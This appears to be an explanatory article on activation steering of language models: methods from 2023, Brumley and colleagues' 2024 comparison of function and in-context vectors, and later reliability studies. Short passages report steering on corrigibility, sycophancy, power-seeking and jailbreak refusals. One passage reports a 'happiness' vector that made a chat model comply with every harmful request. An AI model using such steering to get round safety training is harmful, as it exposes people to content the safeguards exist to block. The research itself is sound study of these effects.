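# Activation steering as an alignment tool: Madeline Brumley's 2024 comparison, its background and what followed

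## The steering methods of 2023 and what their authors hoped for

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal numbers partway through its computation. The vector can make the text more cheerful, more truthful, or more about weddings, and the user doesn't have to retrain the model or reword the prompt. Researchers had made such vectors before 2023, but mostly by a slow search that started afresh for each one. In 2023 several groups published much simpler methods. Some of them hoped that steering would become a tool for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

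### Adding a vector to a running model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes them, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which last only while the model is working on that text. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed afterwards.

These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in the vector at each position. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

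Models can also pick up a task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a decent model will probably write "late", although its weights haven't changed. A prompt is called few-shot if it includes a few worked examples and zero-shot if it includes none.

Steering itself comes down to one line of arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

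GPT-2-XL splits the prompt "I love dogs" into four positions, a start marker and the three words. Each position holds 1,600 numbers, but this simplified example uses one per position, with values of 20, 5, 12 and 8 just before layer 6. A steering vector of −10 and +36, added to the first two positions at strength 1, changes them to 10 and 41. At strength 2 the additions double to −20 and +72, giving 0 and 77. The other two positions still hold 12 and 8 at that point, but the remaining layers work from the altered numbers, and their attention heads can spread the change to later positions.

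All the difficulty lies in finding a vector that does something useful.

### Vectors from contrasting texts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest recipe, which needs two prompts, in *Activation Addition*. To get more loving text, they ran the model on the word "Love" and recorded the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They did the same with "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens, and subtracted the "Hate" numbers from the "Love" numbers. They then ran the user's prompt as far as the same layer, added the difference multiplied by the strength, and let the model continue. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful" when they added the vector.

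Adding the "Love" activations without the subtraction worked less well. Presumably the activations for any two short prompts have a good deal in common that has nothing to do with love, and subtracting removes it. The user still has to find a good layer and strength by trial, with strengths between 3 and 15 being typical.

Turner and colleagues showed the best of three completions for each of their examples, which is weak evidence, but they also measured how often steering worked. For the opening "I went up to my friend and said", they generated 200 completions at each layer with a "weddings" vector and counted those containing any of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". At the best layer, the sixth, over 90% did, against about 2% without steering. The effect is large, but the test used only one opening and a topic that is easy to force into a conversation. The same kind of vector had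 a negligible effect on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, so steering had not simply damaged the model overall.

Results on a more practical goal were weaker. In the October 2024 version of the paper, the team tried to make OPT, an open model from Meta, less toxic. The average toxicity score fell from .134 to .112, about a sixth, while the disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8, more than half. Steering the sentiment of OPT's text from positive to negative raised the success rate from .175 to .432 and disfluency from 8.95 to 24.2. PREADD, another method that required no retraining, had a higher success rate (.631) but much higher disfluency (68.4). Activation addition was therefore competitive, but steering with it already made the text less readable.

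Adding numbers to roughly chosen memory locations in an ordinary program would produce rubbish, and Turner and colleagues admitted they were surprised that steering worked. Their explanation was that models represent features of text as directions in activation space, and that the direction from hate to love stays about the same across many texts. Successful steering is decent evidence for this, though only in the contexts people have tried. It is better evidence than finding a direction that correlates with loving text, because pushing along the direction changes the output.

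A vector computed from one pair of prompts also captures the quirks of that pair. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs, each made up of one text that shows the property to be steered and one that does not. Both texts in a pair were the same multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer that showed the behavior and one ending in the other letter. The vector was the mean difference in activations at that final letter. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks of single questions and leave what the pairs share.

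Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had the larger ambition of changing how researchers study models. Much of the existing work was bottom-up and tried to break networks into circuits by tracing which small components feed which. Zou and colleagues wanted to work top-down, starting from overall patterns of activation and finding which ones go with a concept like honesty. They complained that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual labor, and pointed out that some networks keep working after losing whole layers, which is hard to explain if behavior depends on particular connections. The second argument seems weaker than they suggested, since a network with spare circuits would also keep working.

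Their procedure for reading a concept out of a model has three steps. With honesty as the example:

1. Write texts that bring the concept out. Here the model gets the same true statements once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on these texts and record its activations. For something the model does, such as lying, this means recording at every token of the response. For a concept it merely recognizes, the last token of the prompt is usually enough.
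3. Subtract the activations within each pair, and find the one direction along which the differences vary most. The tool for this is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

The result is a "reading vector", and 5 to 128 texts were typically enough to make one. The method scores new text by multiplying its activations by the vector entry by entry and adding up the products. The honesty vector's scores identified which of the two instructions the model had been given with over 90% accuracy on examples not used to make the vector.

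For control, Zou and colleagues used the same direction to change the model's activations. They could add or subtract it, as in the formula above. They could remove the part of the activations that lay along it. Or they could choose whether to add or subtract it based on which way the activations already leaned, so that a harmful request would register as more harmful and a harmless one as more harmless.

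Their main result was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, chose the true answer 35.9% of the time with no examples in the prompt. Steering raised that to 54.0%, the best result reported at the time. This method made a separate vector for each question by also running the model under the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and taking the difference in its activations, which required more than three times the usual computation. A plain reading vector, made once and applied to every question, reached 42.4%, and a variant of activation addition reached 38.8%.

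In-context vectors, which Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced the same year, also come from contrast pairs. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Researchers run the model on both texts of each pair, find the main direction of difference between the activations, and add it, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at every layer and token position. This is a much heavier intervention than activation addition, which changes the stream at one layer. To change a model's tone, the pair can be a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. For a task with one right answer, Brumley and colleagues paired a question followed by a few random words with the same question followed by its correct answer, such as "France" followed by nonsense and "France" followed by "Paris".

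### Vectors from attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) worked from the bottom up. They mainly wanted to understand what happens inside a model during in-context learning, rather than to control the model. If a prompt shows five words with their opposites and the model then supplies the opposite of a sixth, something in the activations must encode "give the opposite".

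In a crude first test, they averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model read a single word with no examples. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained information about the task, mixed with much other information.

To separate it out, Todd and colleagues looked at attention heads, because heads are the parts that carry information from the examples to the final token. The residual stream is a plain sum:

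stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the layer's feed-forward block + outputs of its attention heads

The feed-forward block is the part of a layer that works on each position separately. Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing the rest of that layer's sum.

For a task t, such as naming capitals, take n prompts with correct examples, p₁ to pₙ. The average output of head a at the last token is

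ā(t) = [a(p₁) + a(p₂) + … + a(pₙ)] / n

Next, spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan stands beside Madrid and Spain beside Tokyo. From a shuffled prompt, p̃, the model can hardly work out what the task is, and it gives the correct answer y a lower probability. Now run the shuffled prompt again with one change, replacing the output of head a by its average from the good prompts. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is that head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

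CIE(a, p̃) = P(y given p̃, with a set to ā(t)) − P(y given p̃)

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 with the head's usual output restored. The CIE is then 0.07. Most heads make little difference. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's CIE over all their tasks and shuffled prompts, ranked the heads, and kept the best: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. The function vector for a task is the sum of what those heads put out on average during that task:

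v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + āₖ(t), for the k selected heads

The selection of heads is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ.

Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). They concentrated on six tasks, among them antonyms, capital cities, plurals and translation into French. The vector raised average zero-shot accuracy on these tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only the queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples in its prompt, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out and are a poor guide to how good the model is at the task. On 34 further tasks, average accuracy with the vector was somewhat lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J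 and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

The vectors also worked in contexts unlike the prompts they came from. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x. The antonym appeared in 0.3% of continuations without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had very little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, and that it contains neither the answer nor the means of finding it.

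### What steering seemed to offer

The best-supported promise of steering was that it needed little computation. Making a vector requires running the model but not training it, so any machine that can run the model can make one. Panickssery and colleagues made one in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. The time saved was modest for models of that size, though fine-tuning also needs more memory. Steering also takes up no room in the prompt, but Turner and colleagues called this a small benefit now that some models could accept millions of tokens. They saw more value in being able to adjust the strength of steering continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not.

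A bolder hope was that vectors might bring out abilities that prompts and fine-tuning do not. The best evidence was that steering could add to the effect of a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change it. The model gave the corrigible answers an average probability of 0.57 on its own, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for such answers, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the vector meant to increase it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. The corrigibility result shows only that the vector improved on one prompt, and a better prompt might have done as well. Turner and colleagues doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill, and they had not studied its effect on reasoning.

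Steering appealed to alignment researchers because it offered direct access to traits that are hard to pin down from outside. Zou and colleagues reported progress on honesty, power-seeking and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak result is perhaps the most impressive. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, refused only 65% of harmful requests under a hand-written jailbreak and 16% under an automatically generated one. With conditional steering on harmfulness, it refused 84% and 83%. However, the share of harmless requests it followed when not under attack fell from 94% to 88%.

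Zou and colleagues tested power-seeking by having Llama 2 chat models play text games that score how much power a player acquires and how immorally it acts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and the immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no loss of game reward. But they got this result by training small add-on modules to reproduce the effect of a vector. This is a much smaller intervention than retraining the whole model, though it still involves training. Another of their experiments showed that steering can also make a model less safe. Adding a "happiness" vector to the 13-billion-parameter chat model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%.

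Turner and colleagues speculated the most, suggesting that a steering vector changes which of a model's goals and priorities are active at a given moment and imagining successor methods with something like a general "Be helpful" vector. The wedding and toxicity experiments don't come close to showing that. Todd and colleagues claimed less. They hoped their work would make models easier to audit and control, and warned that others could use it to inject harmful functions. In 2024, Brumley and colleagues still called steering vectors "an exciting frontier in AI safety and alignment research", since developers can add them to a model that has already been fine-tuned. However, the groups that developed the various methods had tested them on very different tasks.

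## The 2024 comparison of function vectors and in-context vectors

Because function vectors and in-context vectors had been tested on such different tasks, nobody could tell from the published results which method was better, or whether either would work on the other's tasks. In November 2024, Madeline Brumley of the University of Washington and four co-authors published a comparison of the two methods on the same tasks. Function vectors did better on every task with a precise answer. In-context vectors did better on both tasks that called for a change of tone, and on one of those the function vector made the model perform worse than it did without steering.

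Brumley did the work in the summer 2024 round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). SPAR (2024) announced that the round would pair mentors with mentees online for three-month projects. Before studying steering, which changes a model's activations, Brumley had worked on reading them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the right answer from a model's activations even when its output was false. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple classifiers could usually still recover the right answer from the activations.

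### How the comparison worked

Most runs used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For detoxification, Brumley and colleagues also used the base version, which has had no chat training, presumably because the chat model rarely writes anything toxic.

Brumley and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups. The functional tasks, which have one precise answer, were to give a word's antonym, give its synonym, capitalize its first letter, and name a country's capital. A word can have several synonyms, but the scoring accepted only the one in the dataset. The behavioral tasks, which ask for a broad change of tone or conduct, were detoxification and sentiment transfer. In sentiment transfer, the model reads a negative review and should continue with something positive. Brumley and colleagues counted seven tasks but listed only these six.

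The functional datasets came from Todd and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the target answers for the behavioral tasks. It rewrote 1,057 toxic sentences respectfully, shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to 25 words or fewer, and then rewrote each shortened review as a positive one.

The experimenters applied each method roughly as its inventors had recommended. They built the function vector from 20 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added it at layer 11 of 32, while they added the in-context vector at every layer. For the in-context vectors only, they also tried a range of strengths and numbers of contrast pairs and reported the best combination for each task.

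There were three kinds of test prompt for the functional tasks:

- A zero-shot prompt held only the query, such as a country, and a marker where the answer should go.
- A shuffled-label prompt put three examples with mismatched answers in front of the query. The model could see the format but not the task.
- A natural-text prompt placed the query in an ordinary sentence, which looked nothing like the prompts behind the vectors.

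The behavioral tasks had only the zero-shot version. Sheng Liu and colleagues had added the word "Paraphrase:" to their prompts for such tasks, but Brumley and colleagues left it out to test the vector's effect alone. The unsteered model therefore received an angry review with no indication that the output should be cheerful. Its score is a baseline for steering and doesn't measure how well it could do the task if asked.

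For functional tasks, an answer was correct if its first word matched the first word of the expected answer. In natural text, the expected answer could appear anywhere in the output. Classifiers graded the behavioral tasks. A sentiment classifier labeled continuations as positive or not, and detoxified text passed unless a safety classifier gave it more than a 90% probability of being unsafe. Neither classifier measured whether the output kept the meaning of the original.

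Brumley and colleagues also measured fluency, because steering can make a model repeat itself. Their main measure was generation entropy, a weighted average of two entropies, one for the pairs of neighboring words in a text and one for the triples. For pairs, the calculation is

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the first distinct pair's share of all the pairs, p₂ the second's, and so on. A reply with eight word pairs, all different, has an entropy of 3. A reply of the same length that alternates between two words has only two distinct pairs, each with a share of one half, and an entropy of 1. The score catches loops, but a varied string of nonsense would do well on it.

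### Tasks with one right answer

On the capitalization task, the unsteered chat model was right 28.8% of the time. The function vector raised that to 97.1%. With an in-context vector made by Liu and colleagues' method, the model was right only 25.9% of the time. This was odd, because Liu and colleagues had shown that in-context vectors could capitalize first letters.

Brumley and colleagues then changed the layout of the contrast pairs. In the original layout, each pair was a negative example and a positive one, in this case a plain word and its capitalized form. The new pairs used the question-and-answer layout, with a few random words as the answer in one text and the capitalized word in the other. The in-context vector from these pairs scored 66.5%, and generation entropy barely changed (3.21, against 3.23 without steering).

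A choice that looks like formatting therefore determined whether the method appeared useless or fairly good. Each new pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, which seems closer to what the test measures than a contrast between two spellings of a word. The new pairs also resemble the test prompts. Brumley and colleagues thought that in-context vectors overfit to the style of their examples, so this resemblance probably accounts for some of the 66.5%.

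The function vectors also came from question-and-answer prompts, so they had the same advantage. Neither method had this advantage on the natural-text prompts, and accuracy generally fell for both, even though the scoring was more lenient. The function vectors still beat the unsteered model by a wide margin on all four tasks. The in-context vectors remained effective on some tasks but lost nearly all of their effect on others.

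The paper's most solid result is that function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on every functional task in every setting. In-context vectors did worse even with a search for their best strength, so a fairer comparison would presumably widen the gap.

### Changes of tone

The behavioral results are more dramatic but harder to trust. The most complete numbers are in an appendix and cover in-context vectors made with the question-and-answer layout. The ranges show the variation between runs.

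| Task and measure | Unsteered | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment transfer: positive outputs | 23.8% ± 2.1 | 15.4% ± 1.6 | 86.5% ± 4.1 |
| Sentiment transfer: generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Detoxification: outputs not marked unsafe | 67.2% | 40.5% ± 33.1 | 96.2% ± 0.7 |
| Detoxification: generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |

On sentiment, the function vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. On detoxification, its average was also below the unsteered baseline, but the spread is so wide that the average means little, and some runs may well have beaten the baseline. It is unclear which model produced the detoxification figures, because the column heading in the appendix names Llama 2 7B while the caption names Pythia 6.9B, another open model of about the same size.

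The in-context vector had excellent scores, but some of the text it produced was poor. In one example, the steered model answered an insult by printing the answer marker over and over. In another, it kept repeating "However, the law". It did better with a complaint about a car rental company that wouldn't match a price, continuing with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This continuation is positive, but it contradicts the customer's account.

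Brumley and colleagues did not grade the most repetitive outputs. They scored an output only if its generation entropy was above 2.0, and considered an in-context vector only if at least 60% of its outputs passed. The 86.5% sentiment score is therefore a share of the outputs that passed, and the paper does not give the number that failed. Up to 40% could have been excluded. If 40% were, and all of them count as failures, the sentiment score drops to 0.6 × 86.5%, or about 52%, which is still more than twice the baseline. The detoxification score drops to about 58%, below the unsteered model's 67%, eliminating the gain. The real figures are probably better than this.

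Brumley and colleagues returned to the original layout for their main results. The text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker. In-context vectors still beat function vectors on both tasks, so the ranking doesn't depend on the broken outputs. The layout that made capitalization work was therefore the wrong one for tone, and a user would have had to learn this by trial.

Even with a good layout, two in-context vectors with the same strength and number of contrast pairs could affect sentiment very differently, depending on which pairs were used. Higher strengths were often needed for a noticeable effect, but too much strength made the text incoherent. The strength at which this happened varied widely between tasks, so no single setting worked well for all of them.

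### Whether a few heads carry the task

Brumley and colleagues attributed the function vectors' uneven results to the method's assumption that a small group of attention heads carries information about the task. If no such group exists, adding up the heads' outputs doesn't produce a useful vector.

To check this, Brumley and colleagues used the causal indirect effect (CIE), which measures how much restoring one head raises the probability of the correct answer. For each task, they added up the CIEs of the 20 heads with the largest effects. The total was high for naming capitals, where function vectors worked well, and low for detoxification, where they worked badly. The researchers called the correlation across tasks strong but gave no coefficient, and there were only six tasks. They concluded that broad behaviors probably do not depend on just a few heads.

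This may be right, but CIE is a poor test of it. Todd and colleagues designed CIE for tasks with one correct answer, and they scored only the first token of longer answers. This works for an answer like "Paris". But if the toxic sentence is "this food is garbage" and the reference rewrite is "I didn't enjoy this meal", the score depends on the probability of "I". A head that made the model polite might lead it to begin with "The" or "Sadly" instead, and its measured effect would be zero or even negative. Low CIE on detoxification could mean that no small group of heads matters, or that the score fails to detect their effect.

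A second difficulty is that shuffling the answers doesn't hide every task equally well. Pairing countries with the wrong capitals hides the task well. But if each toxic sentence is paired with the polite rewrite of a different toxic sentence, the examples still show rude text followed by polite text. The model can learn much of the behavior from the shuffled prompt, which leaves less for any attention head to restore.

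The correlation is not very surprising, since the method chooses heads for their CIE and the vector should work best on tasks where those heads have large effects. It is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show why only some tasks have such heads.

Function vectors may also have had worse settings for the behavioral tasks. Brumley and colleagues did not systematically vary the vectors' strength, because Todd and colleagues had not claimed that it could be varied and because the text was incoherent when Brumley's team tried. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) later found in *Steering off Course* that adjusting the strength helped function vectors in many models, at least on word-level tasks.

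The choice of layer mattered. Todd and colleagues had chosen their layer using functional tasks. When Brumley and colleagues moved the vector to a middle layer, the average behavioral score improved by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved the score by up to 21.36%. They did not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes. In the appendix figures, the function vectors average about 28% over the two behavioral tasks and the unsteered model about 45%. Judging roughly from those averages, a gain of 21 points would bring the function vectors to about 49%, slightly above the unsteered model, while a relative gain of 21% would bring them only to about 34%.

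With either placement, function vectors stay far behind in-context vectors, so placement doesn't explain the whole gap. But the heads evidently carry some information about tone, and the original setup didn't use all of it. On functional tasks, Brumley and colleagues found no placement that beat the original for either method. Adding function vectors to more than two layers made the text less fluent. They suggested that the model may handle broad behaviors in later layers than precise tasks, and that changing broad behaviors may take a heavier intervention.

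Brumley and colleagues' explanation for the in-context vectors' weakness is more speculative. They thought it unlikely that a single direction in the model's activations would contain the detailed mechanism for a precise task. The capitalization result is evidence against a strong version of this explanation, because a single direction raised accuracy from 28.8% to 66.5% with the right contrast pairs.

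### Conclusions and stated limits

Brumley and colleagues concluded that neither method could replace in-context learning in general. They compared both methods with the unsteered model on the same prompt, not with a model given correct worked examples, so they did not directly measure how much a user would lose by switching. The conclusion hardly needs that comparison for function vectors, which made the model's sentiment worse than it was with no examples. For in-context vectors, it rests more on their unreliability, especially in natural text. A vector may still be able to replace examples on a single task. The function vector for capitalization scored 97.1%, which leaves little for examples to add.

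They also thought that steering might not be a robust way to control language models until researchers better understand the mechanisms behind the behaviors being steered. The experiments support the doubt about robustness, since the method fails when the contrast pairs have the wrong layout. There is less support for the idea that researchers must understand the mechanisms first, because better testing might be enough to find settings that work, even if researchers don't know much about why.

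Brumley and colleagues' most practical recommendation was a shared benchmark with very diverse tasks, several kinds of prompt, and measurements of side effects as well as success. The case for it is strong, because function vectors would have looked excellent if tested only on capitals and antonyms, and the sentiment scores alone would not have revealed the repetitive text.

Brumley and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold on a larger set of tasks, and that two methods cannot represent all bottom-up and top-down approaches. The second warning matters because the two vectors differ in more than where researchers looked for them. The function vector is added at a single layer, and the in-context vector at all layers. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), summarized the paper in two sentences, saying that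 in-context vectors are better for behavioral tasks and function vectors for functional ones, and that function vectors generalize better and do less damage to the text. This describes the scores accurately but omits how much they depended on the layout of the examples and the choice of layer.

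## Why a vector works on one task and fails on another

Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2024 that precise tasks depend on a few attention heads and broad behaviors don't, but they had tested only six tasks on very few models. Later experiments covered dozens of models and well over a hundred target behaviors, and this distinction now looks less important than it did then. It seems to matter at least as much whether the model can already do the task and whether the examples used to build the vector are consistent with one another.

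### Inputs that move the wrong way

Four months before the 2024 comparison, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering had substantial limitations even on questions of the same kind as those used to make the vector. They studied contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of multiple-choice contrast pairs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025) that builds on their work, they tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

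For each question, the model gives both possible answers a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The effect of steering is the change in the gap between the two scores:

effect = (wanted answer − other answer, steered) − (wanted answer − other answer, unsteered)

If the wanted answer leads by 1.0 without steering and by 2.5 with it, the effect is +1.5. If steering instead shrinks the lead to 0.4, the effect is −0.6, which means it pushed the model the wrong way.

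Tan and colleagues found that steering had negative effects on many questions. This was partly because the models favored certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", and this bias affected the results even though the training data were balanced. Some behaviors were also much harder to steer than others, and these were mostly the same in both models. The effects shrank when the researchers added instructions for or against the behavior to the prompt. The vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to show the behavior without steering.

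In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 behaviors in Llama 2. It shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions. For single behaviors, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Two of the researchers, David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, had also worked on the 2024 comparison.

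These figures sound worse than they are, because a tiny push in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one, and neither necessarily changes the model's answer. The average effect was positive for most behaviors, but the figures should still discourage anyone who wants a vector to work on every input.

### Contrast pairs that disagree

To find out why steering works much better on some behaviors than on others, Braun and colleagues looked at the activations used to compute the vectors. They made each vector from 250 contrast pairs, added it at layer 13 of 32, and tested it on 500 other questions.

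A simplified example can use activations with two numbers instead of Llama 2's 4,096. The difference for a contrast pair is the activation for the text with the behavior minus the activation for the text without it, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For an easy behavior, three pairs might have differences of (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Their average, (4, 0), is close to all three. For a hard behavior, the differences might be (4, 0), (−1, 4) and (0, −4). These are about as long as the others, but they mostly cancel, so their average is only (1, 0). Adding that vector to the activation for the text without the behavior moves it a quarter of the way to the other activation in the first pair, slightly backwards in the second and sideways in the third.

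Cosine similarity measures this kind of agreement. For two vectors a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the easy example, the differences have similarities of 0.97, 1 and 0.97 with the steering vector. In the hard one they have 1, −0.24 and 0. Across the 36 behaviors, Braun and colleagues found that higher average similarity went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

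The thesis found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable, where much of the differences canceled out in the average. The vector's length equals the average of each difference's length times its cosine with the vector, so these ratios correspond to cosines of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Even for the behaviors that steer well, a typical contrast pair therefore points about 60 degrees away from the vector, which is less agreement than the example above suggests.

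The other predictor was how cleanly the two groups of activations separate. Draw a line through the average activation with the behavior and the average without it, and mark where each activation falls along that line. The measure is

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within a group

If the two groups' averages are +1 and −1, a spread of 0.25 gives a d′ of 8, and the groups hardly overlap. A spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1, and the groups overlap so much that a shift that is right for one activation is wrong for many others. The behaviors that were hard to steer looked more like the second case. Behaviors with higher agreement also had greater separation, so the two measures probably reflect the same property.

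Braun and colleagues tried seven layouts for the training prompts, some with explicit instructions and some with five worked examples, and no layout clearly beat the rest. Depending on the layout, steering moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way. Vectors for the same behavior from different layouts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering fails on some behaviors because the model does not represent them with a single direction that a vector could follow.

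It is plausible that closer agreement between the differences improves steering, but one result in the thesis doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. When the training prompts included instructions, the differences agreed far more closely, and ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as 500, but steering did not improve. Presumably each pair then contained the same two instructions, which added the same difference every time and revealed little about the behavior. Low agreement is therefore a good warning sign, but a user can't fix a vector by forcing agreement up. Braun called the link a correlation, not a proven cause.

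The thesis also reports that trained classifiers found other directions that separated the two groups well, even for hard behaviors. This is weak evidence that averaging misses a better direction, because the classifiers were trained on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With so few points in so many dimensions, a classifier can nearly always split them perfectly, however they are labeled.

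### Function vectors in 36 models

The work described so far concerned contrastive vectors and broad behaviors. In the 2024 comparison, function vectors had done very well on precise tasks. Da Silva and colleagues, who called the comparison the work most related to their own, tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were all precise: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other European languages.

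They measured how much of the accuracy a model reaches with five worked examples in its prompt the vector could recover when the prompt had none. They also tested task vectors, a simpler method that replaces the activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt containing examples.

| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
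|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 47% of model-task combinations | 76% | 69% |
| Three quarters | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, a function vector came close to replacing five examples in only a fifth of combinations. Searching for better settings raised this to about half. The search covered eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues took the best score, apparently on the same 50 word pairs used for the reported results, so a user who had to choose settings in advance would probably do worse.

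Part of the gain came from making the vector stronger. The sum of a few heads' outputs can be small compared with the residual stream, and multiplying the vector then helps it affect the model's output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the incoherent text in the 2024 comparison, because Da Silva and colleagues checked only the most probable next token. A model that produced "Paris" followed by incoherent text would still pass their test.

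The results on attention heads are harder to reconcile with the 2024 explanation. Brumley and colleagues had used naming capitals as their clear example of a task that a few heads carry out. But on the open model Mistral 7B, the function vector for that task did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model.

Mistral is an extreme example, though. Antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English generally worked best with few heads, while translation out of English needed more, typically 64 or 128. Da Silva and colleagues had no explanation for why English to French should need more heads than French to English. They also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but found no pattern that explained which models could be steered.

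### One concept in several formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that a function vector for a concept such as "give the opposite" depends heavily on whether it came from open questions or multiple choice. They took seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and causes with their effects, and presented each as open questions in English, as open questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple choice. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles between open questions and multiple choice. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, whatever the concept. The vectors evidently contain a good deal of information about the format.

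Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs didn't depend on the format. They ran 1,050 prompts and compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. They kept the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format, and added up those heads' outputs to make "concept vectors". In each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors.

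To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two of English-to-French translation, and tried to steer the model back to the first concept. In one case the concept was antonyms and the last word was "salty". Unsteered, the large Llama model gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and preferred to start a French word. Here is what each vector did:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
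|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The model produced the bracket, for example, because the multiple-choice vector had encoded how answers begin in a multiple-choice test.

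The broader results followed the same pattern as this example. Function vectors had a stronger effect in the format they were extracted from, while concept vectors had a weaker effect there but were more consistent across other formats. Concept vectors can't replace function vectors, because they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They could only strengthen a task that was already in the prompt. The format information in function vectors may well be part of why Brumley and colleagues saw accuracy fall in natural text.

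### Tasks the model can already do

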